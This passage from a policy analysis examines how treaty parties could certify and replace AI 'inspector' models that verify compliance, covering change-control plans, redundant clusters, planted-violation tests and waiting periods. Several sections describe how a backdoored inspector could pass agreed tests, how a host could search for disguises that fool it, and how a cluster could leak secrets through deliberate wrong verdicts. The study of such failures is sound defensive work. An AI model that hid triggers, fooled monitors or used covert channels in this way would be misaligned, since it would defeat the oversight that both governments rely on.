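### Agree the tests and pass marks in advance

The parties could also decide beforehand what a successor must achieve, and automatically accept any model that does. This would remove the political decision on each model. It should also shorten joint trials, since the parties would already have agreed how many wrong verdicts to allow. Together, these two stages might take a month and a half instead of four months.

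The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without coming back. As staff explain in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a public briefing, a plan has to contain:

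- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, alone and in combination with the other changes.

The staff give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the AI to work faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains it, processing becomes 20% faster and accuracy stays within the limit, so no new review is necessary. If the manufacturer also wants to change the dose of the imaging drug used with the system, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover the dose.

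The FDA recommends that these plans include only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. A typical change is retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population. A plan also applies only to the version of the device that the FDA approved with it. A significant change outside the plan requires a new review of both the device and the plan.

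An equivalent plan for an inspector model could allow a successor that does the same inspection task, chooses from the same permitted answers and has error rates no worse than the agreed ones. A model certified for checking code would not automatically qualify to judge whether new models are dangerous. The parties should also follow the FDA's rule of comparing each changed version with the original device. If they compared each inspector with the one before and allowed its error rate to be one percentage point higher, the rate could rise by five points over five successors without any of them failing.

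Devising such rules takes time. The FDA introduced the idea in a discussion paper in 2019, issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and completed it in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Treaty parties could do this work before they freeze a model. They would not have to finish it before using their first inspector, just as a manufacturer that cannot agree on a plan with the FDA can withdraw the plan and still have the device approved.

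The comparison fails in one important way, because a medical device maker has little reason to design a cancer detector to miss certain tumours, but a government might want an inspector that misses its own violations. A model with a hidden trigger could pass every agreed test, and automatic acceptance would then force the other side to use a model it distrusted. Even test cases written after the freeze date would not expose the trigger unless they happened to contain it.

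A compromise is to allow objections only within a fixed period, on listed grounds, and with evidence, such as a wrong verdict that the other side can reproduce. Each government would give up its freedom to refuse without a reason, a freedom the United States used against Russia's aircraft in 2018. Some governments may not accept that, and no rule can physically stop a host from withholding its files.

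### Test only what changed

Engineers rarely retest a whole product after a small modification. If inspector models could be treated the same way, the parties could authenticate a successor by examining only how it differs from the model they already accept.

The United States and Canada apply this principle to the encryption products their governments buy. Under their joint Cryptographic Module Validation Program, private laboratories test each product against the FIPS 140-3 standard, and government staff review the results. A certificate normally lasts five years and covers only the version the laboratory tested. If the vendor later changes less than about 30% of the security features, the laboratory tests the changed features, confirms that the others still work and submits a shorter report. Fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities go through a quicker process.

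Even with these shortcuts, the programme has not kept up with demand. In 2023 and 2024, vendors commonly waited more than a year for the government review after their laboratory had finished. If a vendor fixed a flaw during the wait, its government customers could have to choose between the certified version with the flaw and a safer version without a certificate. At the recent pace, a year in a queue would put an inspector model 3.3 doublings further behind the frontier before its review began.

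In 2024, the programme began offering interim validations to reduce the backlog. Government staff did a lighter review, and in return the certificate lasted two years instead of five. This trade-off would suit inspector models better than encryption products, because a two-year certificate is long enough for a model that is likely to be out of date within a year.

The rule about small changes is much harder to apply to AI models. In ordinary software, an engineer who edits one function can trace which other parts of the program use it and concentrate the tests there. In a model, each training step usually adjusts most or all of the weights slightly, and each weight contributes to many behaviours. Two versions of a model may therefore differ in billions of weights, and testers have no list of behaviours that the retraining left unchanged.

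When Duddu and He trained models to stop revealing protected text, the models also lost a little accuracy on other tasks. A developer can limit the number of weights that change, for example by freezing the original model and training a small add-on. But the add-on helps produce every answer, so it can still have large effects despite its size.

The parties can compare how the old and new models behave, even if they cannot isolate what changed inside them. They could run both on the same 3,000 inspection cases and have specialists study only those where the verdicts differ, which would be 60 cases if 2% differ. This is a sensible way to organise joint trials, and it might save a few weeks when the new model closely resembles the old one. But it does not test inputs outside the 3,000 cases, where a hidden trigger would be, so testing only the changes is a poor rule for the model, though a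 good one for the enclosure's software.

### Certify the training process

If the parties cannot tell from the weights whether a model is sound, they could approve the way developers produce it. They would agree on a recipe, consisting of the training code, the rules for selecting data and the tests along the way, and would extend some of their trust in the recipe to each new model that followed it. This shortens the two stages that take up half of the 12-month estimate. Examiners would check the training as it happened, so provenance would be settled on the freeze date and authentication might take one month instead of four.

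To some extent, the FDA already approves processes as well as products. The protocol in a change control plan has to describe how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. Flu vaccines are an older example. Manufacturers change the virus strains almost every year, and American regulators do not require a new effectiveness trial each time, because they have already licensed the manufacturing process.

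For an inspector model, the parties could use joint training or spot checks to confirm that the developer followed the recipe. Both options require computers that at least one side trusts, and arithmetic that gives exactly the same result each time. Cankaya thinks engineers can reproduce results exactly without identical chips if the record includes everything that affects rounding, such as the chip type, the software versions and how the work was divided among processors.

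A verified recipe does not guarantee a harmless model. Every new model needs new data to cover recent techniques, and someone could hide a backdoor in that data. Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open problem and asks whether the risk of being caught by random checks could deter attempts. A recipe that worked for one model may also produce different behaviour in a larger one. And if someone finds a way to fool one inspector, the same trick may well work on others from the same recipe, so the parties could lose the current model and its replacement together.

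The biggest drawback is that recipes go out of date too. Developers improve their models partly by finding better training methods, and an approved recipe leaves out any found after its approval. Suppose better methods and more computing power each account for half of the frontier's progress, and the joint project keeps up only in computing power. At the recent pace, a model trained with a 12-month-old recipe would then start 1.7 doublings further behind the frontier than one trained with a current recipe.

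With a tolerable gap of four doublings, a starting gap of one and a three-month lag, an inspector can serve for 7.8 months. If the old recipe widens the starting gap to 2.7 doublings, the inspector can serve for only 1.8 months. The parties would therefore have to approve a new recipe about once a year. They could do that before freezing the next model, so it would not lengthen the certification lag, but they would have to run a second certification process alongside the first. Leading developers would also have to reveal recent training methods to a rival, and they may refuse.

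### Run the same inspection on separately trusted machines

Cankaya's design avoids the need for both sides to trust one machine. The host's data centre would contain at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each would have different hardware, different software and its own suppliers. An inspection would work as follows:

1. The monitor's request and the host's files travel through optical splitters, which copy the same signal to all three clusters. A splitter is little more than fused strands of glass, so both sides can inspect it.
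2. Each cluster checks the files against the recorded hashes, re-runs the computation and screens it for violations.
3. The system compares the three verdicts inside the sealed area. If they match, it releases the result to the host and the monitor at the same moment.
4. If they differ, nothing leaves except the fact that they differ, and the parties investigate.

Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used redundant computers that compare their results, although mainly to catch faults rather than sabotage. In a treaty, the comparison would stop the monitor's cluster from slipping a secret into its answer and the host from rigging the result, because each side would have its own cluster to calculate what the answer should be.

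The clusters have to produce exactly the same output, which is harder with a language model than with a simple program. A tiny rounding difference between chips can change one word of a model's reasoning and eventually its verdict. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that gets identical results from language models on several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the arithmetic. Getting identical results from clusters built with different suppliers' chips would be harder.

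Disagreements can also leak information. A cluster can send the monitor one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which causes a failure that should not have happened. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on such faults, beyond which the parties would treat them as suspicious. The design leaves open what an investigation should involve, which is partly a political question.

This arrangement could save years of work on mutually trusted chips, but most of that work would come before the freeze date. It does little to shorten the certification of a new model, because the parties still have to authenticate the model together. If the model has a backdoor, all three clusters running it will give the same wrong verdict.

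### Let each party use its own model

The parties could go further and each put its own inspector model in its own cluster. Each government would then only have to test its own model, which might take a month with the developer's help, and would not have to authenticate the other's or ask where its weights came from. A government could also keep its model's weights secret, so that a host could not practise on a copy until it found a way to fool the model.

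But two different models will sometimes disagree on matters of judgement. Suppose each is right on 97% of true-or-false questions and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 5.8% of questions, or between two and three times on average in an audit of 40 questions. Cankaya's rule that nothing leaves until the clusters agree works when disagreement is rare and a sign of a fault, but here it would block the roughly 91% of audits that contain at least one disagreement.

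The parties would need a rule for cases where the models disagree, and the obvious ones each favour somebody. If a violation counts only when every model reports it, the host can block every finding by supplying a model that never reports one. If one report is enough, the monitor can accuse the host whenever it likes. Requiring a majority of three models would reduce the share of audits with any wrong answer from 70% with a single model to about 10%, if the models' errors were independent. But if the host's model always answers "compliant" and the monitor's always answers "violation", the third party's model decides every case, so the parties would have to authenticate that model after all.

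A better rule would have a disagreement trigger a closer check. It could require the model that reports a violation to identify the lines of code responsible, so that an ordinary program or the other models could examine just those lines. This suits violations that are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. It is less useful for questions such as whether a new model is dangerous, where the two sides may disagree about what the evidence means.

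The host also gives up some secrecy. When every cluster runs the same model, the host knows what the answer should be and can spot a coded message. It can't predict the answers of a model it has never seen, so it can't tell an honest "false" from one that leaks a bit of secret information. The cap on the number of answers then limits the leak, but still allows up to 80 bits a session.

The monitor also takes a risk by placing its model's weights inside a rival's data centre. Cankaya expects the auditing equipment to fill as few as three server racks, which guards could watch closely. Even so, a government might hesitate to send its most advanced model there, and an older one would start further behind the frontier.

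### Which methods could reach a three-month lag

The table applies each method alone to the 12-month estimate. The savings are rough estimates based on the difference between the 12-month and three-month cases.

| Method | Months saved after the freeze date | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the certified enclosure | 1.5 from host certification | 10.5 months |
| Agree tests in advance and accept automatically | 1 from joint trials, 1.5 from approval and installation | 9.5 months |
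| Test only what changed | Little or nothing for a retrained model | About 12 months |
| Certify the training process | 2 from provenance, 3 from authentication | 7 months |
| Run one model on separately trusted machines | Little, since most of the saving comes earlier | About 12 months |
| Let each party use its own model | 2 from provenance, 3 from authentication | 7 months |

No single method shortens recertification to three months, but two combinations could. Both start with a permanent enclosure and tests agreed in advance. The parties would then add either a certified training process or separate models for each side.

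The certified process seems better for checking code, because it produces one verdict that both governments have agreed to accept. Separate models make more sense if developers refuse to share their training methods, or if the two sides want the inspection mainly to reassure themselves and do not need a shared finding to show others.

The weakest assumption in the first combination is that a good training record reduces authentication to one month. If authentication still took four months, the lag would be six months. At the recent pace and with a starting gap of one doubling, an inspector with a tolerable gap of four doublings could then serve for 4.8 months. An inspector checking code, where the estimated tolerable gap is three doublings, could serve for about five weeks.

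## Running an ageing inspector: expiry, disputes and fallbacks

The calculated recertification interval is only an estimate of how long an inspector will stay reliable, so the two governments need a way to notice if the inspector fails early. They also need to agree beforehand what happens if its certification expires before they have approved a successor.

### Planting violations to measure the miss rate

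The most direct check is a seeded test, in which the parties prepare files that contain agreed violations, mix them with ordinary work and count how many the inspector misses. Airports test their security screeners similarly, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The test files contain nobody's real code, so both sides can study every mistake in full.

If an inspector catches all the violations in a test of n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. This is because an inspector with miss rate q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of catching them all, which is about 5% when q is 3/n. Catching all of 60 cases therefore supports a miss rate below about 5%. At the pace of Rowstron's longest audits, 60 cases would take three and a half days on one machine, so the parties could run a test every month.

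The parties should not require a perfect score. An inspector that misses 2% of violations has only a 30% chance of catching all 60 in the test, so it would usually fail. If the parties allow up to three misses, that inspector passes 97% of the time, and one that misses 10% of violations passes 14% of the time. However, three misses in 60 are only enough evidence to claim a miss rate below about 12%.

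To measure ageing, testers have to write new violations each time, using the latest models and methods. A frozen model gives much the same answers whenever it reads the same files, so repeating last year's test would mainly confirm that the enclosure still works. The parties can also give the new files to the successor they are certifying. Any violations that it catches and the current inspector misses show directly how far the current one has fallen behind.

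A good score could still be misleading, because seeded violations are probably easier to find than real ones. A cheating government could take months to find the disguise that best fooled this inspector, while test authors have less time. They also have a reason to hold back their best disguises, because revealing one teaches it to a rival government and stops their own from using it.

The parties also have to decide who writes the test cases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that tests of AI verification use threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. For sensitive work, it suggests a panel trusted by both sides that would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. Part of this already exists on a small scale at the start-up Lucid Computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the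 US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed there, where a government-funded red team (a group that tries to defeat a system) controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. A treaty would need a red team that answered to both governments.

### Ending a certificate by date, milestone or failed test

An expiry date is the simplest rule and leaves little to argue about, but it depends on a forecast of the pace of progress. In the earlier example, the inspector had a 7.8-month interval, but the pace of progress doubled half a year after the freeze date and cut its safe service to 5.4 months. A fixed date would have kept it in use 2.4 months too long. If progress had slowed instead, the same date would have retired a good inspector early.

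A certificate that expires at a capability milestone adjusts to the pace of AI progress. Suppose the inspector has a time horizon of 13.5 hours, one doubling behind the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026, and can tolerably fall four doublings behind the most capable model. Its certificate would end when any model reached 216 hours. But time horizons are hard to measure. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, so the same model could fall far short of the milestone or pass it. A government whose companies had an unreleased model above 216 hours might also not disclose it. Daley points out that agreed measures go out of date too. For example, a limit on training compute does not cover abilities a model gains by reasoning for longer when it is used.

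Ending the certificate after a failed test bases the decision on the inspector's actual work, but a sound inspector will sometimes fail by chance. If it passes each monthly test 97% of the time, it has a 22% chance of failing at least one of eight. The parties could suspend the inspector after one failure and end the certificate only if it also failed a second test with new cases. Another drawback is that by the time an inspector fails a test, it may have been missing violations since the previous one.

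The rules work better together. The certificate could expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the inspector fails two tests in a row or a model passes the milestone. If either side demonstrates a reliable way to fool the inspector, its use for the affected task should stop that day.

### Who gains from blocking a successor

Under a treaty between two governments, either can refuse to approve the next model. Its reasons for refusing depend largely on what the treaty requires if the old model's certificate expires before the next one is approved.

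| If the parties approve no successor | Who gains by refusing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The old model continues | A government hiding violations | The inspector misses more and more |
| Its verdicts lose force | A government that wants to leave the agreement | The agreement lapses without anyone formally leaving it |
| Inspected development stops | A government that is behind, or has secret projects | Pressure to approve a poor successor |

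Letting the old model continue avoids any break in inspections, but it rewards delay in replacing it. Cheating becomes safer each month without a successor, and the government with the more advanced AI benefits most because its systems are further ahead of the inspector.

If the verdicts are no longer binding, a government can escape its obligations by finding fault with every candidate inspector. It would avoid the political damage of withdrawing from a treaty and could say it was only protecting standards.

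Stopping development puts the most pressure on both sides to settle. At Votkinsk, the two governments resolved the dispute over the X-ray scanner within weeks once it was holding up missile shipments. But a government behind in AI might welcome a stop, since its rival would lose more. A government with an undeclared project would gain even more, because only declared work would stop. Companies losing money would also press both governments to accept whichever candidate was ready.

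An honest refusal can also cause these problems. Daley describes how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how practical this was.

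Opponents of an inspector model could always propose another disguise that it has not been tested against. Daley's remedy is to require test evidence before either side can demand more access, and the same rule would suit objections to a successor model. The rule would at least make it harder to withhold approval without a reason, as the United States did for 13 days in 2018.

The treaty could also set a different default for each inspection task.

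### Keeping the old inspector for simple tasks

If the starting gap is one doubling and the doubling time stays at its recent 3.6 months, the earlier estimates of tolerable gaps imply that an inspector can check code for about 7.2 months after its freeze date and distinguish training from inference for 18 months. The software that matches models against an approved list can be used indefinitely. The parties could therefore issue a separate certificate for each task and let each one expire separately.

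People would take over the harder tasks as the certificates expired. Human inspectors can learn about a new training method the week it appears, and they can ask an engineer why a piece of code exists. Baker and colleagues think states could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work more readily than other checks, because they need little new technology. It is less clear how well they work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Intelligence findings are hard for third parties to verify.

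### Whole-Lab Inspection

The most ambitious plan for human inspectors is Whole-Lab Inspection, which AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes for an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centres, question staff and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

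The plan relies on monitoring that companies already do. According to AI Frontiers, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments. To enforce a ban on AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement, inspectors would first check what the jobs using the most computing power were for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or confirm that a data centre can run only finished models.

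A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that this needs no new technology and could support a slowdown of many years while engineers develop better tools. It compares this to the work of American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases.

The obvious objection to inspection is that reading a company's code reveals exactly how its AI works, whereas counting warheads reveals little about how they work. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets easily, because employees change jobs, discuss breakthroughs on internal chat and can be bribed, and because companies cannot keep state hackers out. That may be true today, but it becomes less true as companies improve their security. Daley adds that inspectors in a data centre could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. A rival could also store what it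 collected and use better AI to extract more from it years later.

The second difficulty is scale. Suppose a company's AI agents write ten million lines of code a day and a careful inspector can read 2,000 lines a day. Reading all the code would take 5,000 inspectors. Fifty could read a random 1%, which would expose a widespread violation but probably miss a small one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that even evaluators based inside a company could tell whether work was proceeding safely if AI systems were rapidly building their successors.

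Human inspectors can fill a gap between certified models, but they still depend on AI to read records at this scale. AI Frontiers suggests using the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. But the company could tamper with its own agents, and an outside AI that both governments trusted would be an inspector model, which they would first have to certify. The human inspectors should also take tests with planted violations, since nobody knows how often they would miss a real one.

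Inspectors can also miss hidden projects, because they can visit only the sites they know about. AI Frontiers proposes auditing the few companies that make advanced chips, comparing the number they produce with the number at declared sites, and using satellite images and electricity records to look for any that are unaccounted for.

A milder version has begun inside the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has started working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. Giving that access to a rival government's staff would be a much bigger step.

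That reluctance could be useful in a treaty. If the other side's inspectors came to read the code in person whenever a certificate expired, each host would have a strong reason to approve a successor promptly. The incentive is weaker for a government that is behind, because it has fewer secrets to lose and more to learn.

### Making the frontier wait for the inspector

The parties could instead hold back new AI systems until they have an inspector that can check them. No government has proposed exactly this, but several proposals from late 2026 would slow frontier AI development by similar means.

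Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines American legislation that would include a waiting period. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

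Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Amodei, whose explanation is reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident.

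Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though that may be slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues meanwhile.

The waiting periods should have more effect. If companies applied the 60–90 day wait to every improved model from January 2027, Lifland expects AI to take over all AI research about two months later, or about two weeks later with a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and explains that the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day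 wait hopelessly inadequate.

Fourteen days is about 15% of the fast estimate of the certification lag (3 months), 4% of the middle one (12 months) and 1% of the slow one (36 months). Even 90 days is only a quarter of the middle estimate. But frontier progress doesn't have to stop for the whole certification, because an inspector can still work after some progress. The table shows how much later than expected the frontier would have to reach the inspector's limit to allow six months of inspections. It assumes a starting gap of one doubling and the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

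| Certification lag | Delay needed with a tolerable gap of 4 | Delay needed with a tolerable gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 7.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 36 months | 31.2 months | 34.8 months |

If Lifland's estimate is right, the 60–90 day wait could just about provide the 1.8 months needed to check code after a three-month certification. It would not make a 12-month process workable, but a stronger measure might. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by a year. A measure on this scale would still not make a 36-month process workable.

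These comparisons favour the waiting periods. The forecast delays build up until AI research is fully automated, so they would be smaller when an earlier inspector reached its limit. Each successor would also need a further delay. All the forecasts come from one group or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence.

A fixed wait may also end before the successor is ready. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes an alternative called a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a set capability level for AI research. Treaty parties could set that level at the current inspector's limit, 216 hours in the earlier example, and raise it each time they certified a successor.

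This would help with checking code, because the code would come from people and models the inspector could keep up with. It would help less with judging whether new models are dangerous, since companies could still train models above the limit and somebody would have to examine them. It would also let a government hold back its rival's research by refusing to approve a successor.

A complete halt to training would be easier to verify than a limit on capability. Even an old inspector could help, since it could be an estimated six doublings behind and still distinguish training from inference. However, it could mistake reinforcement learning for inference.

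### The case against pausing

Amodei proposes to slow AI development but calls pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He also believes companies can build it safely. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Under that condition, governments would need a working verification method before they could pause to wait for a better one.

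In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who worry mainly about catastrophe should oppose a pause. Leicht thinks present conditions are unusually favourable, with several private companies competing at the frontier and democracies controlling most of the supply chain, and doubts that these conditions would survive a pause. If only the United States paused, money, chips and talent would move elsewhere. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to join could become a haven for AI development. Leicht expects politicians to pass a domestic ban first and leave the treaty for later, which would bring the drawbacks of a pause with few of its benefits.

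*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that much of AI's progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" that the field would struggle to recover from.

Competition with China dominates the political debate. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that US House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the country would lose its lead under a moratorium. Chinese experts quoted in the same article see American calls to slow down as part of an effort to contain China, so Beijing might suspect the same of a proposal to wait for the inspector.

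Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped alone for the 7.2 months in the table, it could lose most or all of that lead. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which a slowdown would not remove. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

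If the two governments agreed to wait together, they would avoid the worst of these objections, since neither would be stopping alone. The agreement would not deal with the risk from countries outside it, and both that risk and the damage to investment would grow the longer the wait lasted. A two-month delay while officials finish certifying a successor would be fairly easy to defend. With a 36-month certification lag, governments would have to hold the frontier back by two and a half years or more, and few would accept that for the sake of an inspector.
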